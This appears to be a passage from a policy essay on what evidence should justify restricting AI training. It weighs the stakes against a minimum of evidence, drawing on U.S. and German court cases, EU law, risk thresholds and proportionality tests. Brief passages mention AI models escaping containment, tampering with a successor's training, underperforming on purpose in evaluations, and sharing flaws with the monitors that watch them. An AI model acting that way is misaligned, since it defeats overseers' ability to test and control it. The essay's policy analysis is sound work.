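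In a footnote, though, Wright confined the inverse relationship "to reasonable limits", citing a case in which the worst kind of nuclear accident was so improbable that regulators needed to give it only minimal consideration. He also stressed that the remedies were mild. EPA had ordered a gradual reduction rather than a ban, and the mining company got a reasonable time to stop because the risk to drinking water was somewhat remote. Another part of the same Clean Air Act required proof of actual harm before EPA could start setting national air standards. Wright found that stricter requirement reasonable because the process would cause so much disruption, which is how a supporter of the evidence rule would reason. *Ethyl* is therefore good authority for a waiting period on incomplete evidence, but much weaker authority for an immediate halt.

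The main dissenters thought that the evidence was too poor even for a gradual reduction. They called the agency's decision "a blind stab through a curtain of ignorance" and quoted an acknowledgment in an internal EPA memorandum that none of the cited studies of contaminated dust directly implicated exhaust lead in harming anyone. Lead levels in Americans' blood later fell sharply as refiners removed lead from petrol, so the agency was right to worry. But one success doesn't vindicate the method, because a government that acts on weaker evidence will also act against some dangers that turn out not to exist.

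*Ethyl* concerns how small a probability of harm can justify action when the harm is severe. It is compatible with the Supreme Court's benzene ruling four years later, which interpreted a different law and dealt with how well an agency must establish that a significant risk exists.

### A tip about a gun and a tip about a bomb

It is harder to decide what to do when almost nothing supports the estimate, as with the employee's unsupported story in the earlier example. In the closest American case, an anonymous caller told the Miami-Dade police in October 1995 that a young man in a plaid shirt was carrying a gun at a particular bus stop. Officers went there and saw nothing suspicious, but they frisked a 15-year-old in a plaid shirt and found a gun.

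In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held the search unlawful. The caller had not explained how he knew about the gun and had predicted nothing that the police could check. An accurate description of a shirt shows only that the caller has seen the person. In a separate opinion, Justice Kennedy added that a truly anonymous informant "can lie with impunity".

Florida and the federal government asked for a "firearm exception", which would let police act on such tips because guns are so dangerous. The Justice Department argued that officers should weigh the nature and immediacy of a threat together with the reliability of the tip, and gave the example of a bomb outside a courthouse. The Court refused to create the exception. Justice Ginsburg agreed that "extraordinary dangers sometimes justify unusual precautions", but noted that the low standard for a frisk already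 reflected the danger of armed suspects. She left open whether police would need the same signs of reliability before searching someone reported to be carrying a bomb.

The justices left open whether a bomb tip would be enough. The case concerned a brief search, so it does not support a long detention on the same evidence. For AI, it suggests that an authority might inspect a laboratory immediately on a weak report of an extreme danger, then decide what to do next based on what it finds. A regulator would usually have better evidence than the Miami police had, because an employee who gives their own name can answer questions and face consequences for lying.

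### Catastrophes with unknown probabilities

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, defends a precautionary rule for catastrophes, although he is a well-known critic of precaution in general. The strong form of the precautionary principle requires regulation even if nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm, and it puts the burden of proof on those who create the risk. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejected this version as "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, creates risks. For example, a government could delay new medicines by halting AI training, or let companies build dangerous systems by allowing it.

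Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argued that it makes sense to take precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible. He gave three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate that a catastrophe can have a large expected loss even if its probability is small. Politicians may put off precautions because the costs are immediate and the benefits may come long after they have left office. And sometimes nobody can assign a probability to the catastrophe.

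Economists call this last situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. The stakes rule needs a probability to multiply, and here there is none, but a regulator can sometimes decide without one. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. It is worth adopting wherever the true figure lies in that range. But this breakeven analysis does not help when the possible harm ranges from nothing to human extinction and the possible benefit from nothing to trillions of dollars.

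A regulator might then turn to the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which one option brings either $100 or a bullet and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds would do well to take the second option. The philosopher John Rawls thought that maximin makes most sense when nobody has reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so that officials need not guard against every disaster anyone can imagine.

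Sunstein applies this to AI only conditionally, writing that if aggressive measures are justified, one reason is that the risks may be catastrophic and no one knows enough to assign probabilities to the worst cases. He also warns that eliminating a worst case can be very expensive, create new uncertain risks or rule out potential "miracles". AI developers hope for large benefits, so Rawls's second condition doesn't hold for AI as a whole. It comes much closer to holding for a 60- or 90-day waiting period, which only delays the benefits. A long halt is harder to defend with this argument.

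Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, reached a similar position through cost-benefit analysis. In *Catastrophe* (2004), he argued that governments neglect improbable disasters such as asteroid strikes and accidents in scientific experiments, even though a tiny probability of an enormous loss can still be a large expected cost. When the probability is unknown, he suggested calculating how high it would have to be to justify the spending. If a government spends $100 million a year to eliminate the risk of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, it breaks even at an annual probability of one in a million. Officials then only have to judge whether the real risk is probably above or below that figure, which is much easier than estimating it. They still have to put a dollar value on the loss, however, and human survival has no market price.

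All of these arguments are stronger when nobody could recover from the loss. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, distinguishes two meanings of the word. In the first, precautions preserve "option value", the freedom to choose later with better information. A developer can restart a training run after a needless halt, but may be unable to recall a model that has copied itself onto machines around the world. In the second, some losses are different in kind because nothing could replace what is gone. Courts can tolerate some wrong verdicts because they can learn from them and do better in later cases, but there would be no later cases after human extinction. Sunstein also points out that time makes every loss irreversible in some sense. This applies to the losses from a needless halt too, but they leave a society that can correct its policy.

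### A duty under international law

The lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further, arguing in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They accept that scientists have not agreed on a probability, and that most experts who warn of this danger do not consider it highly likely. Their argument combines the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, with the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. They conclude that if the possible harm is large enough, a lack of scientific certainty cannot excuse a government for doing nothing.

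The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration of 1992. As given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, it says that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". The declaration concerns the environment, so Druzin and colleagues have to extend the principle to AI, and they acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact legal content. Even if they are right, a duty to act need not be a duty to halt training. The declaration only rules out one reason for delay, and a government could arguably comply by requiring reports and audits. Because it mentions cost, it also leaves room for the weighing that the stakes rule involves.

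### Numerical risk tolerances

Regulators of other dangerous industries already set limits on risk. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses this and other examples to explain how a similar limit could work for AI. An AI developer or its regulator first chooses a type of harm and the highest acceptable probability of it. Before a major decision, such as starting a large training run, the developer estimates the risk and compares it with the limit. If the estimate is too high, the developer adds safeguards and estimates the risk again.

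In its review *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) looked for suitable figures in other industries. It focused on events that kill at least 1,000 people, which was Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe at the time.

| Event | Highest tolerable probability | Broadly acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| Failure that prevents safe flight and landing (US aviation) | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Not specified |
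| Death of a member of the public (UK nuclear power) | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | Below 1 in a million per plant-year |
| Event killing 1,000 or more people (range suggested by IAPS) | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year | About 100 times lower |

All of these figures are far below the probabilities that courts use as standards of proof. A regulator that was 99% sure a model would not kill 1,000 people in the coming year would still face a risk 100 times the most lenient IAPS limit. The IAPS researchers thought that Anthropic's own thresholds probably allowed too much risk. They also recommended stating each limit as the absolute risk that a model may add to a given baseline, rather than as a percentage increase.

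Regulators who followed *Ethyl*'s inverse relationship would have to make the limits stricter for larger disasters. A one in 10,000 annual chance of killing 1,000 people amounts to an expected 0.1 deaths a year. The limit for an event that would kill a million people would have to be one in 10 million a year to keep expected deaths the same.

Using such numbers to trigger restrictions on AI has two problems. The upper and lower ends of the IAPS range differ by a factor of a million, so the choice of limit could easily determine whether a model passes. The estimates that developers would compare with the limit are also unreliable, and Koessler and colleagues add that developers would have an incentive to produce artificially low ones. They still think that agreeing on a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has a valuable model, that the model's risk is acceptable.

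For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk limits inform decisions without determining them. Experts would work out how a model might cause the harm, identify the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and make that capability the trigger for extra safeguards. If the limit concerned attacks with biological weapons, for example, the developer would test whether a model could guide a novice through the difficult steps, and would have to add safeguards if it could. Nobody would have to estimate the probability of an attack each time. The trigger would depend on the stakes, and the developer would use evidence about the model to decide whether it had been reached. Koessler and colleagues expect risk estimates to play a more direct role if they become more reliable. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits.

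### Calls for a halt on present evidence

Several groups and individuals think the existing evidence already justifies the strictest restrictions. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing more powerful systems. As Druzin and colleagues recount, its signatories wrote that companies were racing to build digital minds that nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They treated the inability to rule out a catastrophe as a sufficient reason to stop, without arguing that one was probable.

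In October 2025 the same institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely. The ban would come first, and evidence of safety would be needed to lift it. Olle Häggström reasons similarly when he compares the industry to a car in fog near the Grand Canyon, whose driver should stop without first establishing that the edge is probably ahead.

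Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a different argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want governments to agree on an international halt because they expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. Being this confident, they don't need a rule that allows action on small probabilities, but they do need to persuade others. Someone who puts the danger at 5% could support a halt only because of the stakes.

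People who believe AI is extremely dangerous do not always demand a halt. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate (ARI 2026). The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They said that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", citing that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. They asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They described these measures as a minimum, so some may also favour a halt, but signing the letter did not commit them to one.

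The 2023 letter also illustrates a drawback of acting on small probabilities. The companies did not pause, and no catastrophe occurred in the next six months. A 1% danger fails to materialise 99 times out of 100, so this does not refute the letter. But a government that halted training at every 1% danger would usually stop something harmless, and would have to keep public support through a long series of apparent false alarms. It could defend a two-month wait much more easily than an open-ended ban.

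### Making developers prove safety

The proposal to ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe shifts the burden of proof from regulators to developers. Who carries the burden seldom matters when the evidence is good, because one side can meet the standard of proof. But there may be little evidence either way about a new kind of AI system, and then the side with the burden almost always loses. Supporters of the stakes rule want that side to be the developer, and they can also argue that the developer already holds most of the evidence and can produce it far more easily than a regulator can. The benzene opinion acknowledged that Congress sometimes shifts the burden in this way.

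Developers may object that reversing the burden of proof would require them to prove a negative. Testing cannot establish that a model will never do something terrible. If the law required such proof, it would amount to a ban.

Other industries avoid the problem by requiring a more limited claim. Operators submit a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The operator of a British nuclear plant does not have to show that an accident is impossible, but it must keep the risk to the public below one in 10,000 per plant-year. It must also reduce that risk further wherever reasonably practicable, until regulators consider it low enough to be broadly acceptable.

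Aircraft designers can support claims about very rare events without a billion hours of flight. Suppose that an aircraft can land safely as long as one of two control systems works, and that each has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both will fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. Engineers can test each system for long enough to support the one in 100,000 figure, then show that a single fault, such as a fire or a shared power supply failing, would not disable both.

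An AI developer could make the same kind of argument for a limited use. It might show that a model cannot carry out the steps needed to escape from its computers, or that the developer's safeguards would contain the model if it tried. The regulator could then let the model work on its successor for three months, under specified monitoring, and require a new safety case before any extension. The developer would have to justify only those three months of use.

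This answers much of the objection, but it works best for the less dangerous models. A developer can test whether a weak model lacks an ability, but for a very capable model the developer has to argue that it will not use abilities it has, or that safeguards will stop it. The aviation calculation also depends on independence, which is hard to establish for AI. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both may have the same flaw, and adding more copies would not reduce the risk the way a second control system does in an aircraft. Engineers also understand how aircraft parts wear out much better than anyone understands why a model behaves as it does.

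A legislature that shifts the burden of proof therefore still has to choose what developers must prove and how convincingly. The Supreme Court's caution in *Addington* against demanding proof that nobody could supply applies here too. If a statute required developers to prove a risk as low as one in 10 billion when nobody can yet estimate their systems' risks that precisely, it would stop every developer, including any with safe systems. A more workable statute might let a developer end a waiting period by showing that its model lacks specified dangerous capabilities, and require a fuller safety case only for models that have them.

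## The case for weighing the stakes but keeping a minimum of evidence

Under the combined rule, a larger danger strengthens the case for action, but evidence is still required. European courts have developed a similar approach, called proportionality, which requires the state to show that a measure is suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim.

### The three steps

Suppose a government orders a developer to keep a new model out of AI research for 60 days, because officials fear that the model has a hidden fault and would pass it on to its successor. The developer challenges the order in a court that applies a proportionality test.

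The court first asks whether the order is suitable, meaning whether it would help at all. Few laws fail this step. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy describes one that did in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*. It required people who wanted only a falconry licence to pass a shooting test, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found no connection between shooting and proper falconry. For the waiting period, the government would need some evidence that testers could find the fault in 60 days and that someone would look for it, since otherwise the successor would inherit the same fault two months later.

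The court then asks whether the order is necessary, which it is not if a less burdensome measure would work equally well. Germany once banned puffed-rice sweets, such as Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses, because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. The Constitutional Court struck down the ban because a label would have protected shoppers just as well. By the same reasoning, a government may not halt training if examiners inside the company would prevent the same harm. The size of the feared harm makes no difference here, because the halt would add to the developer's burden without making anyone safer.

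The stakes rule, as defined earlier, has no such step. If an audit costing $30 million and a halt costing $3 billion would each avert $10 billion of expected harm, both pass the rule's test. A sensible official would choose the audit anyway, but under proportionality the developer can insist on it.

Judging necessity requires evidence of how well different measures work compared with each other, and for AI there is very little of it. If an audit would catch 90% of hidden faults and a waiting period 95%, the audit is less effective, so the waiting period still counts as necessary. When it is unclear which measure works better, German judges tend to defer to the legislature. A developer that wants an audit instead of a halt therefore has a strong interest in showing that audits work.

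Finally, the court asks whether the order is balanced. Even the mildest measure that works can be too burdensome for what it achieves. The court has to consider how bad the fault would be, how likely it is, and how much anyone knows about either. A modest chance of stopping a fault that would otherwise spread to every later model might justify sixty days of slower research, but an indefinite halt would need stronger grounds.

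### Alexy's two laws and the weight formula

*On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) sets out two laws for this last step. Under the first, the more a measure damages one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. Under the second, the more heavily an interference with a right weighs, "the greater must be the certainty of its underlying premisses". A halt would therefore require a more important aim and better evidence than an audit would.

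Alexy combines the two laws in a weight formula:

Wᵢ,ⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) ÷ (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

The letters *i* and *j* stand for the competing principles. In the waiting-period case, *i* is the developer's freedom to run its business and *j* is public safety.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Iᵢ | How severely the measure restricts the developer's freedom | Moderate: 2 |
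| Iⱼ | How severely public safety would suffer without the measure | Serious: 4 |
| Wᵢ and Wⱼ | How much each principle matters in general, whatever the case | Assumed equal, so they cancel out |
| Rᵢ | How reliable the assumptions about the burden on the developer are | Reliable: 1 |
| Rⱼ | How reliable the assumptions about the benefit to public safety are | Plausible: 0.5 |
| Wᵢ,ⱼ | The weight of the developer's freedom relative to public safety in this case | 2 ÷ (4 × 0.5) = 1 |

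The intensities and general weights are 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. Reliability is 1 if the assumptions are reliable, 0.5 if they are plausible and 0.25 if they are merely not evidently false. The developer's freedom prevails if the result is above 1, and public safety prevails if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1, as here, is a stalemate, so the legislature may choose whether to impose the waiting period.

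The results for other measures and other grades of evidence show how the two laws interact. In every case, the danger is serious, the general weights are equal, and the burden on the developer is certain.

| Burden on the developer | Reliable evidence | Plausible evidence | Evidence not evidently false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, such as incident reporting | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Moderate, such as a 60-day wait | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
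| Serious, such as a halt in training | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The state may act wherever the result is 1 or less. It can therefore demand reports on the weakest grade of evidence, but it needs plausible evidence for the waiting period and reliable evidence for the halt. The formula thus produces the evidence rule, even though it also counts the stakes. If the danger were only moderate, every number in the table would double. The waiting period would then require reliable evidence, and no grade of evidence would justify the halt.

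### Whether the numbers are arbitrary

Alexy developed this structure partly to answer critics such as the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that weighing has no rational standards and that judges do it "either arbitrarily or unreflectively". Other critics accept that judges must weigh but reject the arithmetic. They point out that light, moderate and serious are ranks, which give an order but not the distances between them. Nobody has shown that a serious burden is exactly twice a moderate one. The waiting period would score 1.5 and be unlawful if a moderate burden counted as 3, but it would score 0.75 and clearly be lawful if a moderate burden counted as 1.5, even though nothing about the developer or its model had changed.

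Alexy concedes much of this. He thinks that nobody can measure interference with a right on a continuous scale, and that lawyers sometimes struggle even to tell light interference from serious. He replies that the formula's real premises are judgments, such as "this restriction is serious", that somebody has to defend with arguments, and that each number only illustrates one of them. He doubles the values at each grade because he thinks rights should be harder to override as an interference becomes more severe. On a finer scale he describes, with nine grades, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub scores 256 if the values double at each grade. If they instead rise from 1 to 9 and the judge subtracts one side from the other, it scores only 8.

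His best evidence is that courts do make such judgments and explain them. The satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and in a later issue used a slur for his disability. A German court awarded the officer 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court regarded the award as a serious interference with free expression. It found that "born murderer" was a moderate injury at most, because the magazine had made similar "born" jokes about other people, and that damages for it were therefore unlawful. It upheld the damages for the slur, which it considered a serious injury because it humiliated the officer. Other judges might have graded the insults differently, but the court gave reasons that they could dispute.

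This answers Habermas better than it answers the objection to the arithmetic. The judges in the *Titanic* case had only to compare one grade with another, and any rising set of numbers would have led to the same result. The spacing between the numbers matters when the facts are uncertain, as they are in almost all disputes about advanced AI, because someone has to decide how much a merely plausible danger should count. A regulator should not rely on a close score, but the formula is still useful as a checklist because it makes officials grade the evidence separately from the danger, whereas the stakes rule lets them hide weak evidence inside a single probability.

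The grades are also easy to adjust afterwards. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld a ban on cannabis products even though it considered the legislature's factual assumptions uncertain and only "maintainable", which Alexy treats as the middle grade of reliability. He infers that the ban interfered with liberty at most moderately, since a serious interference would have scored 2 and been unconstitutional. Someone facing prosecution might well consider the interference serious. An AI regulator with only plausible evidence could similarly justify a halt by calling the interference moderate.

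The formula does not set a minimum of evidence either. Alexy accepts that the right to life has more general weight than freedom of action. If safety has a general weight of 4 and business freedom a weight of 1, a halt on the weakest grade of evidence scores exactly 1, and the state may impose it. *From constitutional discretion to the positivist weight formula* makes the related criticism that the equation fails to express how Alexy's own two laws limit what lawmakers may choose. *Una vez más* also treats the laws as conditions that every legitimate decision must meet, and finds the way the formula expresses them mathematically badly flawed. A legislature that wants a minimum would have to write it into the statute as a separate condition. Courts have added their own minimums in at least three areas of law.

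### The German dragnet search

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police looked for "sleepers", terrorists who attract no attention because they live like everyone else. In the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, a local court ordered universities and population registry offices to hand over data on men born between October 1960 and October 1983. The police received about 5.2 million records and compared them with a profile of Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and came from certain countries. About 11,000 records matched. Together with matches from other states, nearly 32,000 records went into a national database, but the searches did not identify any sleepers.

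State law allowed such a search only if there was a "present danger", meaning that harm had begun or would almost certainly happen very soon. Some courts reasoned that another attack would be so terrible that the mere possibility of one was enough. A Moroccan student at Duisburg University challenged the search, and he won in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006).

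The judges accepted that the greater the threatened harm and the milder the interference, the less probability and certainty the state needs. But they held that even when the most important interests are under threat, "the requirement of sufficient probability cannot be dispensed with". For a search this intrusive, the state had to show a specific danger, with facts making it sufficiently likely that harm would occur in the foreseeable future. Signs that somebody was preparing an attack would meet that standard, but the general threat of terrorism since 2001 would not.

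This minimum is lower than the one in the state's own statute. The court did not require a present danger, in which harm is almost certain to occur very soon, because most searches would then come too late to help. It also accepted that a danger can be specific even if the harm might occur at any time over a long period, as long as facts support it. An AI regulator would need the same allowance, since it might have good evidence that a model was unsafe without knowing when it would cause harm. Test results showing that the model had tampered with its successor's training could meet this standard. A survey in which most experts were worried about automated research probably could not, because it describes a general threat.

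Six of the eight judges agreed that the lower courts were wrong. Justice Haas, in dissent, defended what German lawyers call "reverse proportionality", under which the police may act on a lower probability as the possible damage grows. Haas also considered the search a minor interference, because the state already held the data and almost everyone in it remained anonymous in practice. Much of the dispute was about how intrusive the search was. This suggests that an AI regulator and a developer could agree on the evidence and the rule and still disagree about which rung a measure belongs on.

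The majority regarded the search as severe partly because the people it affected had done nothing to prompt it. A developer whose model has just broken into another company's computers has given cause for a restriction. An industry-wide halt would be closer to the dragnet because it would also stop companies with clean records, so on this reasoning it should require stronger evidence than a halt aimed at one developer.

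The same court was more lenient in the pandemic. In *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court held that curfews had to satisfy the ordinary standards for restricting rights "in every respect". But it upheld the curfews, and the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties organisation, complained that it had given parliament wide latitude at almost every point. The judges mainly checked whether parliament had a scientific basis for its decisions. Lex-Atlas' *Final decisions on the federal emergency brake* notes that the factual questions arose mostly when the court considered whether the measures were effective and necessary. Nobody needed to prove that the virus was dangerous, because it was already killing people. Judges might well treat a halt the same way after a major AI disaster, but the 2006 decision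 is the better guide to how they would treat one before then.

### Pfizer and the antibiotic in animal feed

The European Union's Court of First Instance set a different kind of minimum of evidence in a case about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to animals to make them grow faster. As Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle*, officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people, making a group of related medicines useless. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the EU's member governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from animal feed. Pfizer, the world's only maker of virginiamycin, sued.

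Pfizer had a respectable scientific case. Denmark had banned the additive first, although its doctors did not yet use this group of medicines for human infections. The EU's own expert committee on animal nutrition examined the Danish evidence and found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. It thought a full risk assessment would require measuring how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted a new study on live rats, and the committee replied only that the study added nothing new.

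In September 2002 the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme. The judges held that the authorities did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real or of how serious the effects would be. Nor did the authorities have to wait for the harm to occur, since that would defeat the purpose of precaution. The D.C. Circuit had reasoned similarly about leaded petrol. But the European judges also held that a government may not base a preventive measure on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture".

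To get beyond conjecture, the authorities had to obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, normally from independent experts. They could reject the experts' conclusion only if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. The Council met this standard because it could cite studies linking the use of virginiamycin in feed to resistance in people.

This minimum concerns how well the government has investigated. It sets no minimum probability of harm, so it suits dangers whose probability nobody can yet estimate. An unsupported story from one employee would not meet it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on runaway automated research preliminary and sometimes mixed, but an assessment like theirs might be enough, because the Pfizer court tolerated gaps of that kind.

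The weakness of such a standard is that a determined government can meet it fairly easily. The judges gave the Council broad discretion and would have overturned its conclusion only for a manifest error. Segnana defends this restraint, arguing that scientists can estimate a risk, but whether society should accept it is a political choice, and scientists are not accountable to voters. That is a good argument for letting governments set the acceptable level of risk, but it is less reassuring to a company that believes the government has misread the science.

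*Pfizer* also supports a waiting period more strongly than it supports a halt. The Council banned one use of the drug, in animal feed, and called this an interim measure it could reconsider after further research. A waiting period likewise keeps a model out of one use while investigators look for better evidence.

### Winter and the Navy's sonar

American federal courts require a higher minimum of evidence for preliminary injunctions, which are orders that require or forbid an action until the court decides the case. In the US Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California, where at least 37 species of marine mammals live. The groups said that sonar could cause the animals permanent hearing loss and other serious injuries, and that the Navy should have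 prepared a full environmental study. The Navy replied that it had used sonar there for 40 years without a documented injury to a marine mammal.

The lower courts sided with the groups. Among other restrictions, they ordered the Navy to shut down its sonar whenever someone spotted a marine mammal within 2,200 yards of a vessel, up from the Navy's existing limit of 200 yards. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court, held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough when the plaintiffs had a strong legal case.

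The Supreme Court called that standard too lenient and said the groups had to show that irreparable harm was likely. It described an injunction as an "extraordinary remedy" that requires a "clear showing" (quoted in FDA Law Blog's *Supreme Court Clarifies Preliminary Injunction Standard*, 2008). The Court did not decide whether the groups had met this minimum, because it found that even a likely injury to the animals would not outweigh the Navy's need to train against enemy submarines. Its test has the same two parts as the combined rule, a minimum of evidence and a weighing of harms.

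The word "likely" makes this the strictest of the three floors for a danger that is improbable but enormous. If a regulator had to meet it before stopping a training run, good evidence of a 5% chance of catastrophe would not be enough. The main drawback of the combined rule is that a stricter floor prevents a government from acting on more of these dangers. However, *Winter* does not require Congress to set the floor this high. The case concerned what private plaintiffs must show to get an emergency order from a court, and a statute could give an AI regulator its own powers and a lower standard.

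The Court was also much less demanding about the Navy's predictions. The Ninth Circuit had dismissed the Navy's concerns about its training as speculative. The Supreme Court replied that concerns about an injunction's effects are almost always speculative, and it deferred to the senior officers' predictions. It added that the Navy could seek relief before it became unable to train enough forces, because "by then it may be too late". Environmentalists could have made the same argument for protecting the whales early. Because the Court was deferring to military judgment, a security agency asking for a halt might receive similar deference, but a private developer predicting that the halt would ruin it might not.

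The Court also pointed to milder remedies. The groups' underlying claim was that the Navy had to prepare an environmental study, and a court could order work on the study without stopping the sonar. Looking for a milder remedy is close to the necessity step in European law. If a court found that a developer had skipped a required risk assessment, it could likewise order the assessment and let training continue.

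### Proportionality in tests of AI models

Proportionality has begun to enter AI regulation through one of its milder demands, that developers test their models. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) considers when a regulator may require a developer to run a particular test. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and EU law requires the regulator's demands to be proportionate. According to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), members of its AI Office helped write the article. They did so in a personal capacity, but the article still offers some insight into how European regulators may approach the problem.

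They apply the three steps to tests. A test is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It should reflect real conditions, detect meaningful changes in what a model can do, relate to a specific danger and follow sound measurement practice. A test is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes money, computing time and intrusiveness, such as access to sensitive parts of a model. A test is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh the information it provides, given the latest estimate of the model's risk, the confidence in that estimate and the size of the company.

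They propose starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones only if the results are worrying or inconclusive. They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap because it shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in the real world, but success proves little because the task is so much easier than a real attack. BountyBench better matches the conditions in which security experts work, but it requires the developer to set up several systems. CyberGym covers the most weaknesses and appears to cost the most. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first, and the others only if the model did well on it.

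This is a sensible design for the bottom of the ladder, where each step produces the evidence for the next. It works only if a failed test shows that the model lacks the ability, so testers would have to rule out that the model underperformed on purpose. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how much information a test must provide to be suitable, or how to establish that two tests are equally effective. The final balance still requires what they call a normative judgment.

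The article weighs the burden of a test against the information it produces. For a harsher measure such as a halt, a regulator has to weigh the burden against the harm it would avert, and the article offers no way to measure that harm. Under its approach, testing continues until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. The article does not say how high the estimate must be, or how confident the evaluators must be, before the regulator may restrict the model. It also does not say whether the developer may use the model for AI research during testing. If the tests took two months, the model could do much of the work on its successor before anyone had the results. A waiting period would prevent this, but the article sets no standard of evidence for imposing one.

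## A worked comparison of the three rules

A legislature can calculate the standard of evidence for a waiting period or a halt instead of borrowing one from the courts. In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan derived the standard of proof from the harm that each kind of mistake does. His derivation shows how closely the evidence rule and the stakes rule are related. With some invented figures, it can also illustrate how much harm an evidence floor could do.

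### Standards of proof from the costs of error

Ligertwood (1976), in *The Uncertainty of Proof*, goes through Kaplan's reasoning. Let P be the probability that the accused is guilty, F the damage from a false alarm (convicting an innocent person) and M the damage from a miss (acquitting a guilty one). Convicting risks a false alarm, so its expected damage is (1 − P) × F. Acquitting risks a miss, so its expected damage is P × M. A jury that wants to do the least damage should convict when P × M is larger than (1 − P) × F, which rearranges to:

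P > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same formula outside law, to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the usual allocation sequence. If wrongly keeping a kidney in the sequence is twice as bad as wrongly taking it out, the threshold is two-thirds.

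*On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test* (Page, 1983) applies similar reasoning to a drug that relieves nausea in pregnancy but may cause birth defects. The relief is worth $300 million, and if the drug is harmful it will do $1 billion of damage. Banning a safe drug loses $300 million of relief. Leaving a harmful one on sale costs a net $700 million, because the women who take it still get the relief. The threshold probability of harm for a ban is 300 ÷ (300 + 700), or 30%. That is also the benefit divided by the possible harm, so Kaplan's formula and Judge Hand's give the same answer. A 50% standard would be right only if the harm were exactly twice the benefit.

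Page then imagines 1,000 such drugs, of which 300 have a 10% chance of being harmful, 500 a 40% chance and 200 an 80% chance. A regulator with a 30% threshold bans 700 drugs and should expect 340 of those to be safe and 30 harmful drugs to stay on sale. At Page's prices, those mistakes cost $123 billion. A 50% threshold would lead to fewer mistakes, with 40 safe drugs banned and 230 harmful ones left on sale, but they would cost more, at $173 billion.

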